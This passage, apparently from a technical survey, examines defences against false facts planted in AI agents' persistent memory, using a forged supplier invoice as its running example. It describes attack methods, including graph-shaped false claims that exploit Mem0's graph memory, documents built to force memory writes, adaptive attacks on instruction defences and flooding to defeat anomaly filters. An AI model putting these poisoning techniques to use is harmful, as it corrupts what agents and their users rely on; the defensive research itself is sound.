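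Karunanidhi's attack stated each false answer three times. A system that compared entries might have detected the repetition, but a filter that examines one entry at a time cannot. Genuine facts also recur, particularly important ones, so repetition alone doesn't show that a fact is false. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can also plant so many similar entries that they become the norm, which defeats a defence that looks for unusual ones.

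A filter that rejects implausible statements helps only against careless attackers. Having fifteen playlists is as believable as having twenty, and one account number looks much like another. The filter would also reject many genuine changes, which are often surprising and are among the most important things for a memory to record.

PromptArmor caught 42.50% of MPBench's weak-signal cases with few false alarms, so these cases do leave traces, probably because of their subject matter. Dash and colleagues gave every attack a harmful goal, such as stealing credentials or bypassing authentication, and their published examples include a claim that a user wants all authentication steps skipped. A guard model can flag that claim as dangerous to act on without any evidence of whether the user said it. The paper reports the weak-signal classes together, so readers can't tell how many plain fabricated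 facts the detectors caught.

The benchmark may also have made detection easier than it would be in practice. Dash and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and a fixed template for each type of attack, so a retrained detector could learn patterns specific to that model and those templates. Even with this possible advantage, the retrained detectors missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks.

The best evidence that a filter can recognise bad memories from their wording comes from a baseline in Chen and colleagues' study, a small classifier that scores only the text of a stored experience. They trained it on whether each experience had led an agent to make mistakes. While flagging 10% of harmless experiences, it found 52% to 61% of the risky ones on two of their three benchmarks. This is far better than chance, but the classifier learned to predict harm rather than falsehood, and the experiences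 were guidance on how to do tasks, which contains much more information a classifier can use than an account number does.

The traces are real, but they are mostly signs of dangerous advice or a particular way of writing, and an attacker who only needs to change a number can avoid both. Neither Karunanidhi nor Dash and colleagues tested a retrained detector on plain statements like the one about playlists. Such a detector would probably catch some of them, but there is little reason to expect it to catch most.

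### What filters are still good for

Filters remain useful against documents written to force a memory write. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model scan documents for their sleeper attack before the assistant read them, and the best scanner scored above 0.96 out of 1 at locating the planted passages. They also trained small classifiers on models' internal activations, and these separated poisoned from clean documents almost as well. Telling the assistant not to save memories from outside content was less dependable. One optimised version of these instructions cut the storage rate on Kimi K2.6 to 6.2% for conversational memories, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the researchers adapted the attack to it.

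Blocking documents that contain commands pushes the attacker towards plain statements. OpenClaw rarely stored plain statements on MPBench, so a filter that blocked commands would remove most of the danger to OpenClaw. The filter would help HERMES much less, because HERMES stored most of the plain statements.

Simple filters are also fast. The first three stages of Karunanidhi's filter take tens of microseconds per item. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes a defence that runs keyword checks first and reserves analysis that needs more computation for entries that pass. Its total delay is under a millisecond per write.

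A filter could also sort claims by how much harm they would do if false. It can easily recognise that a document gives new bank details for a supplier, even though it can't tell whether 9052 is the right account. Rejecting every such document would prevent the firm from recording genuine changes, so the filter would have to pass these documents to another check that uses more than the wording. For example, the retrieval screen that Torres and colleagues propose rejects memories that contain directives, but it also looks for contradictions and assesses whether the source is trustworthy.

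Giving a filter more information than the wording doesn't guarantee that it will catch false facts. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, trained a small model to manage a memory using source labels and related stored records as well as the new text. The model selected at least one poisoned record for 92.2% of the attacked questions before training, and still did so for 59.6% after training.

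## How does a check against trusted facts work?

A check against trusted facts compares each new claim with a trusted node, such as the bookkeeping assistant's entry for Harrow Timber's account ending 4417. Comparing that number with the 9052 on the invoice is easy, but it is harder to establish that both numbers refer to the same detail about the same supplier.

### From an invoice to a verdict

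The procedure runs as follows.

1. A language model or a set of rules extracts the claim from the text as an anchor, a relation and a value. The invoice yields (Harrow Timber, payment account, ending 9052).
2. The system decides which stored entity the anchor refers to. The invoice might say "Harrow Timber Ltd" or only "Harrow", and the firm might also buy from a company called Harrow Tools.
3. It maps the relation to a standard form, because "bank details", "remit to" and "account for payment" mean the same thing on an invoice.
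4. It fetches the trusted node for that entity and relation, if one exists.
5. It converts both values to a common format and compares them, so that two ways of writing one account number don't count as a difference.
6. It returns "agrees", "conflicts" or "unknown".
7. It stores a claim that agrees. If the claim conflicts, it quarantines the claim or asks the bookkeeper. An unknown claim needs a policy of its own.

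Systems differ mainly in how they find the stored entry to compare with a new fact. MOSAIC, the memory system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieves the stored entities whose embeddings are closest to the new one, and a language model then judges whether any of them contradicts it. *AtomMem* (2026) first narrows the search to facts that share participants or dates with the new one. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes Engram, which looks up the exact slot formed by a subject and a relation, registers a conflict if the slot already holds a different value, and calls a language model only for ambiguous cases. Similarity search tolerates unusual wording but may not return the trusted entry. A slot lookup finds the entry if the system has identified the right entity and relation.

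*Knowledge-Aware Self-Correction in Language Models via Structured Memory Graphs* (Saha, 2025) describes a very simple version that checks a model's answers instead of its memory writes but makes the same comparison. Saha wrote roughly 20 factual prompts and a small graph of correct triples. The model, DistilGPT-2, got seven prompts wrong, and the check corrected all seven in under half a second each. Since Saha wrote both the prompts and the graph, this shows only that the lookup works when the right triple is in the graph. The check also wrongly flagged the statement that the Statue of Liberty is in NYC, because the graph used "New York City" and the program compared the names letter by letter.

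Some write-time checks compare a claim with its source text rather than with trusted facts. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) describes a gate that queries a language model several times about whether the source text supports a candidate fact, and admits the fact if the average score is high enough. This can catch facts that a model invented while summarising, but it would admit 9052 because that number appears in the invoice.

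### What counts as a conflict

Luo and colleagues define a conflict precisely, because ShadowMerge, their attack on graph memories, works by creating one. They need three definitions.

- The anchor neighbourhood *N*ₖ(*a*) is the set of entities that can be reached from the anchor *a* by following at most *k* relations in the memory graph. A question about Harrow Timber leads the system to this part of the graph.
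- The relation channel *C*ₐ(*r*⁺) = {*r* : *r* ≃ *r*⁺} is the set of relation names that the system treats as equivalent to *r*⁺ around the anchor *a*, because it merges them under one standard name or retrieves them together.
- Given a genuine relation (*a*, *r*⁺, *v*⁺), another relation (*a*, *r*⁻, *v*⁻) conflicts with it if *r*⁻ ∈ *C*ₐ(*r*⁺) and *v*⁻ ≢ *v*⁺. In words, both relations have the same anchor and the same channel, but their values are incompatible.

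In the example, *a* is Harrow Timber, *r*⁺ is "payment account", *v*⁺ is 4417 and *v*⁻ is 9052. The plus and minus signs record what the researchers know about the two values. A memory system has no such labels, and this definition of conflict is symmetric, so the system needs the trusted node to determine which value is suspect.

Gao and colleagues use the word "anchor" differently. Their "trusted anchors" are trusted memories already in the store, so they correspond to trusted nodes.

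### One value, several values, and values that change

Two different values are incompatible only if the relation allows one value at a time. Two dates of incorporation for the same company are a mismatch, but two products are not, because a company can have many. Saha's graph shows how easily a system can mistake an additional value for a mismatch. It corrects "Mount Everest is in India" to "Mount Everest is in Nepal", which is an improvement, but the mountain stands on the border between Nepal and China. A check that allowed only one country would also reject a true statement that Everest is in China and replace it with Nepal.

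Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, ran into this problem with Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of an attribute. The probabilities tend to concentrate on one value, which is wrong for attributes such as hobbies or places visited, so Nous also keeps a log of every value it has seen. Without that log, its score on questions that draw on several sessions fell from 55.41 to 50.00.

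Whoever sets up the check has to decide which relations can have only one value. A supplier could have two bank accounts, for example. If the firm allows for that, the check will treat 9052 as a second account and find no mismatch. For payment accounts, it is therefore safer to allow only one value and have a person approve exceptions.

Other relations have one value at a time but change over the years. Engram gives each fact a period of validity, so it can record that someone used to work at Tencent and works at Moonshot AI now. *TOKI* (2026) separates the time when a fact was true in the world from the time when the system recorded it. With dates like these, two employers need not conflict. The dates help less with the invoice, because the thief's number is also presented as current. When two claims clearly contradict each other and their order in time is known, Engram marks the older one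 as no longer valid, so it would invalidate the older number, 4417.

A check can use finer categories than "agrees" and "conflicts". StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), classifies a matched pair of claims as consistent, duplicate, update, explicit conflict, implicit invalidation, temporary exception or uncertain. A memory that only has to stay current can accept updates automatically, but a security check can't do that for bank details, because the forged invoice looks like an update.

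Implicit invalidation occurs when a new fact makes an old one untrue without mentioning it. If Harrow Timber's bank closes, the account ending 4417 can't still be in use, even though no new claim gives another number. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios, and the best model evaluated reached 55.2% overall accuracy. A check that only compares values in the same slot would miss these conflicts.

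### A missing fact is not a false one

Suppose an invoice arrives from Pell Joinery, a supplier the firm has never used. The accounting system has no account number for it, so the check has nothing to compare with. The check should return "unknown", because "conflicts" would block every new supplier and "agrees" would treat an unverified claim as confirmed.

Saha removed a quarter of the triples from the graph to test what happens when facts are missing. The check then left false statements about the Eiffel Tower, the Mona Lisa and the boiling point of water unchanged. This is the right behaviour for a program that corrects only what it can contradict, but it means a check against trusted facts protects only the facts that someone has entered.

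A store can return fewer "unknown" results if it also records negative facts. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data infrastructure, recommends that agents record what is known not to hold, including rejected hypotheses and excluded options. If the bookkeeper phones Pell Joinery and learns that the account on the invoice isn't theirs, the assistant can store that result. Checking a later invoice that names Pell Joinery and gives the same number would then return "conflicts" instead of "unknown", even if there were no correct number on file.

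The policy for unknown claims matters because the first value to arrive can gain an advantage. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes the Conflict Resolution Tracer, a program that manages a memory shared by several agents. The program commits a claim directly if its slot is empty. If a forged invoice in Pell Joinery's name arrives before the genuine one, the false number fills the slot and the true number is then treated as the conflicting claim. A firm can avoid this by storing the first number as unverified and not using unverified entries as trusted nodes.

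### Putting a number on the match

A real system can rarely determine with certainty which entity a text refers to or whether two relation names mean the same thing. It can combine these uncertainties by multiplying three probabilities. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

P(same entity) × P(same relation) × P(values conflict) = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

Each probability is calculated given that the earlier conditions are met, so the last one is the chance that the values conflict given that both claims concern Harrow Timber's payment account. The check quarantines any claim that scores above 0.7.

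| Invoice | Same entity | Same relation | Values conflict | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Harrow Timber in full | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.84 | Quarantined |
| Says only "Harrow" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.44 | Stored |
| Comes from Pell Joinery | no trusted node | – | – | none | Unknown |

The false number passes in the second case, although it differs from 4417 just as much as in the first. With the other two probabilities unchanged, the probability of the entity match would have to be about 79% for the check to catch it, since 0.7 ÷ (0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.79. The low score reflects doubt about which supplier the invoice refers to and is not evidence that 9052 is right. A check that stores everything below the threshold therefore handles uncertain cases as if they agreed with the trusted facts.

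A better check would consider every entity the name might refer to. Suppose "Harrow" means either Harrow Timber or Harrow Tools, with a probability of 0.50 each, and the firm has a trusted account number for both. If 9052 matches neither number, the claim conflicts with a trusted node whichever company sent the invoice. Adding the two scores gives 0.44 + 0.44 = 0.88, which is above the threshold. If the firm has a trusted number for only one of the two, the score stays at 0.44, and it makes sense to ask the bookkeeper which company sent the invoice.

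The score estimates how likely the claim is to conflict with the trusted node, not how likely it is to be false. If Harrow Timber really had changed banks, a genuine invoice would also score 0.84.

### What graph memories do with conflicts now

ShadowMerge shows what happens when a memory stores such conflicts without checking them. Luo and colleagues tested assistants for medical questions, shopping and office tools, all using Mem0's graph memory, which several users shared. In each of 113 trials, the memory received 20 unrelated exchanges, one genuine exchange about the target entity and one from the attacker. Another user then asked five related questions.

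The attack produced the attacker's intended answer 93.8% of the time on average (94.5% for the medical assistant, 90.0% for shopping and 97.0% for tools). In 95.8% of cases, the false relation entered the graph and attached to the intended anchor. When the system retrieved the relation, it ranked first 91.6% of the time. Answers to unrelated questions barely got worse, so an operator watching general performance would probably not notice the attack.

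On a smaller sample, Luo and colleagues had a language model reword the attacker's text before storage. The attack's average success rate was 91.3% with or without rewording, although rewording lowered it by 10 percentage points for shopping and raised it by 8 for tools. Rewording usually keeps the entity, relation and value, which are what the graph stores. The attack also worked 80% of the time on Graphiti, tested only on a sample of the tool tasks.

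These rates apply to false claims shaped to fit the graph. When the researchers submitted the false claim as plain text, it succeeded only 28.9% of the time. The system often attached the claim to the wrong entity, filed it under an unrelated relation or failed to retrieve it. The genuine evidence was also limited to a single exchange about the target entity.

The gap between 28.9% and 93.8% is encouraging for a defender, though. The attack does well because it places the false value under the same anchor and channel as the true one, which is the place a check against trusted facts covers. A false claim filed elsewhere is harder to detect but less likely to come up when someone asks the question. Luo and colleagues propose checking for conflicts when relations are written and checking consistency when they are retrieved, but they call these design directions and did not test them.

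### Detecting a conflict doesn't settle it

When a system finds two incompatible values, it still has to choose between them, and many systems favour the newer one. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, show how an attacker can exploit this. One contradicting message from another participant was enough to make Graphiti mark a true fact as expired. Graphiti's default search ignores these marks, as Murshed found, but an agent that searched only the facts still marked as valid gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

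The AGM model, the standard formal theory of belief revision, shows the same preference for new information. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published it in 1985. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) surveys the model and its three operations: expansion adds a belief, contraction gives one up, and revision adds a belief while giving up whatever would make the whole set inconsistent. After a standard revision, the new claim always follows from the revised beliefs (*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, 2026). A memory built on this rule would accept 9052 and drop 4417. Credibility-limited revision relaxes the rule and accepts only credible claims, so it needs some way to judge credibility before revising.

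Truth maintenance is a related technique, which Doyle introduced in 1979. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each belief, and when a reason fails, it withdraws every belief that depended on it. *PACMI* (2026) applies this to agents' memories to find later entries that rest on outdated evidence. In the bookkeeping example, it could trace the notes that depend on 9052 once the firm had rejected that number, but it would not help the firm decide whether to reject it.

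When a new memory contradicts an old one, some systems let the agent or a person decide what to keep. In *Memanto* (2026), the agent replaces the old memory, keeps it, or stores both with a flag for human review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar options. MOSAIC updates the old entry if the new evidence is more authoritative, rejects the new one if the existing evidence is stronger, or flags both for a person. Letting the agent choose is risky here because it has just read the forged invoice and may have no other evidence, while the bookkeeper can phone the supplier.

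Jlassi and colleagues' Conflict Resolution Tracer instead gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, the average of its recency, the strength of its evidence and the past reliability of the agent that wrote it. When two claims conflict, the program accepts the one with the higher score. But if the scores differ by less than 0.05, it keeps the existing claim active and stores the new one as pending.

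The default settings would not protect the account number. Suppose the 4417 entry is a week old and came from a database, which gives it 0.90 for evidence, while today's invoice counts as a document and gets 0.75. The same agent wrote both entries and has a neutral reliability of 0.50. Recency halves every 24 hours, so it is about 0.01 for the old entry and 1 for the new one. The old entry, 4417, then scores (0.01 + 0.90 + 0.50) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.47, and the new one, 9052, scores (1 + 0.75 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.75. Even a new claim with the weakest class of evidence, which gets 0.10, would score 0.53 and replace 4417. A firm that used the formula for bank details would have to give recency much less weight.

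The option of keeping both claims helped with ordinary conflicts. On questions answered from web sources, the Conflict Resolution Tracer rejected an available correct answer in 3.92% of the cases it decided, compared with 12.19% for a rule that always kept the latest claim. On synthetic data, the rates were 12.73% and 23.28%. But the Tracer decided only 20.61% of the web cases and 57.73% of the synthetic ones, while the rule decided 89.49% and 96.56%. Neither data set contained facts planted by an attacker.

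In Singh's approach, Nous uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate value instead of choosing one immediately. Every new claim has a reliability *r* between 0 and 1. If there are only two candidate values, the claim multiplies the odds of the value it states by *r* ÷ (1 − *r*). For example, if 9052 starts with a 5% chance of being right, a claim that states 9052 with a reliability of 0.6 raises this to about 7%. A reliability of 0.96 would raise it to about 56%, making 9052 the more probable value.

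The defence therefore depends on how *r* is set. When a language model estimated it from the wording, confidently worded false claims received an average of 0.96. Singh's defence instead caps *r* according to the channel through which the claim arrived. In a simulation with four trusted observations of the true value, one false claim always changed a memory that keeps the latest value. A majority rule withstood three false claims but always failed against ten. With *r* capped at 0.2, even fifty false claims did not change the memory. When Singh removed the cap and trusted the false claims as much as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time, so the protection came from the judgement about the source, not the arithmetic.

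### Tests of write-time checks

Gao and colleagues ran the closest published test of a check against trusted entries. For each candidate memory *x* and each trusted memory *m* in the store, their check computes a risk:

risk = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*)

Here *a* measures how many words the two texts share, *s* indicates a mismatch in structured items such as domains, email addresses or endpoints, and *u* indicates words that announce a change, such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the candidate if its highest risk against any trusted memory exceeds 0.58. If *s* and *u* are each 0 or 1, the formula implies the following thresholds.

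| Mismatch in a structured item | Words announcing a change | Word overlap needed for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | About 7% |
| Yes | No | About 51% |
| No | Yes | About 84% |
| No | No | Never rejected |

This comparison is much cruder than the one in the seven steps, since it extracts no triples and identifies no entities or relations. If an invoice lists the number 9052 with no mention of a change, the result depends on whether the program treats an account number as a structured item. If it does, the check rejects the invoice when about half the words overlap with a trusted memory. Otherwise, the risk can't exceed 0.45 and the false number passes. A memory that mentions a change and shares nearly all its words with a trusted one can be rejected even if no value differs.

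The check is crude, but it worked well against the attacks it was designed for. When a single record carried the whole attack, the share of responses that followed the attacker fell from 45.37% to 4.77%. The check was less effective when the attack was spread over several records (51.73% to 22.54%) or took effect only when a particular task came up (76.72% to 27.80%). Across all 1,227 cases, the rate fell from 62.55% to 20.09%.

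Only 277 of these cases planted false facts. The others planted preferences, instructions or task states, and Gao and colleagues give no separate result for facts. The small drop in performance without an attack, from 94.40% to 93.71%, is also weak evidence about false alarms. The genuine memories in that test were stored without being checked, because the check needed them as its trusted entries. A supplier's honest notice of new bank details would get the same risk score as a forged one with the same wording.

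Most other tests concern outdated facts. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, built a memory that withdraws an entry when newer evidence contradicts it. In a controlled test where the facts reversed completely, it scored 0.950, compared with 0.210 for a memory that kept the latest write and 0.309 for an agent with no memory. Good results on outdated facts don't carry over to planted ones, because a forged invoice is also newer evidence that contradicts an older entry.

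None of these studies measures how often comparison with trusted values stops plain false facts that an attacker has planted in a working agent. Singh comes closest with a small coding assistant, whose memory of one repository resisted a confident false claim about the project's database. That memory gave the claim little weight because the claim came from the web, so the result is better evidence about judging sources than about comparing values.

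## Where can the trusted facts come from?

The bookkeeping assistant can question 9052 because the firm's accounting system already holds 4417. Many claims have no such record to check them against, so the assistant needs another reference or has to return "unknown". A useful reference covers the claim, is reasonably up to date, and can't be altered by whoever made the claim.

| Reference | What it covers | How current it is | How an attacker could reach it |
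|---|---|---|---|
| Official record, such as an accounting system | Only what the firm has entered, but including private facts | As current as the last entry | By getting write access, or by fooling someone who has it |
| Curated knowledge graph | Public facts in one field | Depends on its maintainers | Through the sources it draws on |
| Evidence found by search | Most public topics, few private ones | Can include today's news | By publishing a page |
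| The model's trained knowledge | Widely published facts | Stops when training ends | Through training data, though text in the context can also change the model's answers |
| The user's confirmation | The user's own life, preferences and decisions | Current when the user answers | By deceiving the user |

Other stored memories can also serve as a reference, but they sit in the same store as the suspect entry.

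### Records, curated graphs and the user

The accounting system is a good reference for 4417 because whoever writes an invoice can't edit the system's records. It would be less reliable if the assistant could update supplier records itself, since the assistant might copy 9052 from the forged invoice and later find that the record matches the invoice. The record can also be out of date, for instance if Harrow Timber has changed banks. The support for using official records is mostly reasoning like this, because researchers have tended to test these checks on benchmark data, not on a firm's books.

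A curated knowledge graph covers public facts that no firm would enter for itself. *TrumorGPT* (Hang, Yu and Tan, 2025) describes one for checking health claims. A language model helps build the graph from recent, verified health news, and each fact is a triple, such as (SARS-CoV-2, causes, COVID-19). The system also turns each new claim into a triple. A matching triple in the graph, or a short path between the claim's subject and object, counts as evidence for the claim. A language model then reasons over the graph to reach a verdict.

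Hang and colleagues write that a statement is usually untrue if no link or short path connects its terms in a knowledge graph. This rule treats missing facts as false, though they acknowledge that knowledge graphs have gaps and are hard to keep up to date. A short path is also weak support for a statement, because it shows that two things are related but not how. A vaccine and the disease it prevents are close together in such a graph, so the false claim that the vaccine causes the disease would also pass this test.

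The user is the only authority on some personal facts, such as a preference for morning meetings. Unlike the number of playlists in Karunanidhi's example, which Spotify's own system records, these facts have no official record. The obvious way to check them is to ask the user. The answer should come through a channel that outsiders can't write to, such as a button in the interface, because the links Microsoft found can deliver text to an assistant as if the user had typed it.

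The user's confirmation is much weaker evidence when the fact is about someone else. A bookkeeper who confirms 9052 after glancing at the invoice adds no new evidence. Phoning Harrow Timber would add some, if the phone number came from an older record and not from the invoice.

### Fact-checking with outside evidence

A search can reach far more facts than a curated graph. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that agents should search for evidence as a defence, because false content can steer them even when it contains no instructions. For example, an agent looking for a cheap flight might find a website that promises to refund 90% of the ticket price after three days. The agent should act on that offer if it is true, so the defence has to establish whether it is.

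Schlichtkrull points out that automated fact-checking, an established research field, already works on this problem, and adapts its steps for agents.

1. **Claim selection.** Searching takes time and money, so the agent first decides which claims deserve it. Human fact-checkers often start with the claims that could do the most harm. For the bookkeeping assistant, a supplier's new bank details would come well before its new opening hours.
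2. **Evidence retrieval.** The agent looks for independent material that supports or refutes the claim. False claims tend to recur, so Schlichtkrull recommends searching databases of published fact-checks.
3. **Source appraisal.** The agent gathers evidence about how reliable the claimant and the other sources are.
4. **Verdict.** The agent weighs all this and decides whether to accept the claim. It needs a fixed policy for cases where it finds no evidence or where the evidence conflicts.

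A fifth step explains the decision to the user.

To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 fictional scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each, a search has returned a misleading document, and the model must decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The table shows how often, in percentages, the document was included, for five of the 19 models and on average. A fact-check here is a sentence refuting the document, and a source warning is a critical description of whoever published it.

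| Model | No defence | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.0 | 21.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| Command R+ | 98.3 | 76.7 | 38.3 | 31.7 |
| Average of all 19 | 88 | 39 | 15 | 5 |

Without a defence, fake-charity attacks succeeded almost every time. Schlichtkrull had expected them to be hard to detect, because people want to donate quickly after a disaster, before good evidence appears online.

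These results show how models use evidence but leave open whether an agent could find it. Schlichtkrull prepared the fact-checks and source warnings in advance and put them in the prompt, so the models never had to select a claim or run a search. Even when given a correct refutation, they still passed on 39% of the documents on average. The main test also contained no truthful documents, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. This makes some of the best results hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the test, went from passing on 78.3% of the documents to none when given a source warning. It may have used the warning well or may just have started rejecting everything.

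Live fact-checking is harder. Schlichtkrull reports that in 2024 the best systems judged 60–65% of real-world claims correctly. Current systems probably do better. He also warns that attackers can plant false evidence for a fact-checker to find, and advises care with agents that can make payments. A search would probably not find an account number to check the Harrow Timber invoice against, since few suppliers publish theirs.

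### How often models follow a false statement

A model can use its trained knowledge without a search, but text it has just read can override that knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often a false statement in the context does so. The study gave five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a certain film. It placed one sentence asserting a wrong answer before each question.

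He also tried two variations. In one, the model first answered without the false sentence, then saw it in the next turn, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In the other, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt said that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. The first column of figures shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no document, and the other columns show the percentage on which it adopted the false answer.

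| Model | Correct with no document | False sentence shown first | Shown after the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1 | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Rates near 100% look alarming, but they partly reflect the set-up. The false sentence was in the user's own message, and a model could reasonably take it as information the user wanted it to use. On many questions the model also had no correct answer to defend. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.5 and Claude adopted the false answer just as readily for the third of the questions about the most widely viewed subjects (98.7% each). When they had already given their own answer, they still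 switched on 71.0% and 71.7% of these. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for GPT-5.5 here, which is its figure for the most obscure subjects.)

*MisleadQA* (2026) avoids the problem of missing knowledge by using only questions that a model answers correctly without context. Across six models, false context led to the intended wrong answer 75.38% of the time. A true statement that didn't apply to the question did so 29.26% of the time. This could happen at a firm without an attacker, for instance if the model retrieved a correct entry about Harrow Tools when asked about Harrow Timber.

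*Task Matters* (2025) found that, on tasks that require only knowledge from training, models more often give the answer they learned in training when the passage contradicting it is implausible. This offers less protection against an attacker, who can choose a plausible falsehood.

The last column of the table is the most useful for a defender. With the false sentence still in the prompt, one instruction reduced the rate from above 97% to 12% or less for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini. These models could evidently still produce the answer they had learned in training. The instruction worked much less well on Llama and DeepSeek, and Jeripity Venkata notes that nobody has tested such prompts against an attacker who tries to defeat them.

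### Do false facts given by prompt go deep?

A model can repeat a false fact without treating it the way it treats facts from its training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this difference, which they call belief depth. They put 24 false facts, in four classes of plausibility, into Llama 3.3 70B one at a time. The least plausible class included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A subtler class held technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The other two classes were invented events, one set before the end of the model's training data and the other after it.

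They compared three ways of putting a fact in.

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- **Direct editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed the particular weights associated with a fact.
- **Training on synthetic documents.** A model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

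A false entry retrieved from persistent memory is most like the first of these, because it reaches the model as text in the context.

The researchers first tested whether the model used the false fact in tasks that involved it only indirectly. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers then challenged the false fact in three ways. They told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

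Direct editing did poorly throughout. The other two methods gave similar results until the pressure began.

| Test | Fact given by prompt | Fact trained in through documents |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks | The model generally used it | The model generally used it |
| Instruction to answer from common sense | Large drop | Slight drop |
| Four-turn debate | The model often gave it up | The model mostly kept it |
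| Ordinary truth probe | Usually read as true | Usually read as true |
| Probe trained to find implanted facts | Read as false | Read as false, except for the most plausible facts |

The least plausible facts were weaker than the rest even after training. For most of the others, longer reasoning didn't help. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens and switched from one version of the fact to the other while reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

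The last two rows of the table concern linear probes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the total gives its verdict:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

Here **h** is the list of activations, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that true statements score high and false ones low. Slocum and colleagues trained their ordinary probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35. For most of the facts, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false, whether the fact had come from a prompt or training documents.

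The stricter probe learned from examples of implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But when they implanted facts by training the model on synthetic documents, the probe missed all the invented events from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before it. The researchers caution that a probe may succeed by detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the fact.

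In these experiments, the false facts began to take hold at somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents, so a single forged invoice would not corrupt a model's trained knowledge. When the researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, only the least plausible facts became weaker. Developers who train a model on its users' stored memories might therefore make a planted fact much harder to remove, even if they had labelled the memory as doubtful, though the study did not test that case.

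### Asking again in a clean context

If a false fact in the context leaves the weights unchanged, a system could recover the model's trained answer by asking the question again without that context. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which tested this method as a defence for persistent memory.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) provides a way to describe the comparison. It defines a belief shift as a change in the model's answer *y* to a question *x* once some context *c* has accumulated:

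*p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) → *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

The left side gives the probability of each answer with an empty context, and the right side gives it with the context included. A check would compare the model's empty-context answer with the value in the new claim.

Suppose an invoice sent to a British firm gives the standard rate of VAT as 25%. The system would open a session containing neither the invoice nor any stored memories and ask the model for the standard rate. The question shouldn't mention 25%, since even one sentence can sway the answer. The model would answer 20%, and an ordinary program would report a mismatch. An agent like HERMES, which loads its stored memories at the start of each session, would have to turn off that loading for the check, or the planted fact could be loaded into the new session too.

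It matters that a program, rather than a language model, makes the comparison. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested a similar comparison by models, using false medical evidence. Two small models answered from their own knowledge, then were shown their answers next to the evidence. They became slightly more uncertain but still tended to accept the evidence. Having another model flag the evidence as implausible or dangerous helped about as little. Larger models might do better, but a program that compares two values has no tendency to accept the evidence.

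A clean answer can be wrong. When given no document in Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 38% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek V3 failed on 60%. If all of those failures were confident wrong answers, a check that relied on the model's answers would have disputed the same shares of true statements. The questions included many obscure subjects, so the rate of false disputes should be lower for common knowledge, and lower still if the model is allowed to say that it doesn't know. The VAT rate might also have changed since the model was trained. A mismatch is therefore a better reason to consult an official source than to reject the claim.

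The method doesn't help with Harrow Timber's account number. The correct clean answer is "I don't know", and if the model guessed instead, it would raise a false alarm over a genuine invoice.

### Detecting a conflict from activations

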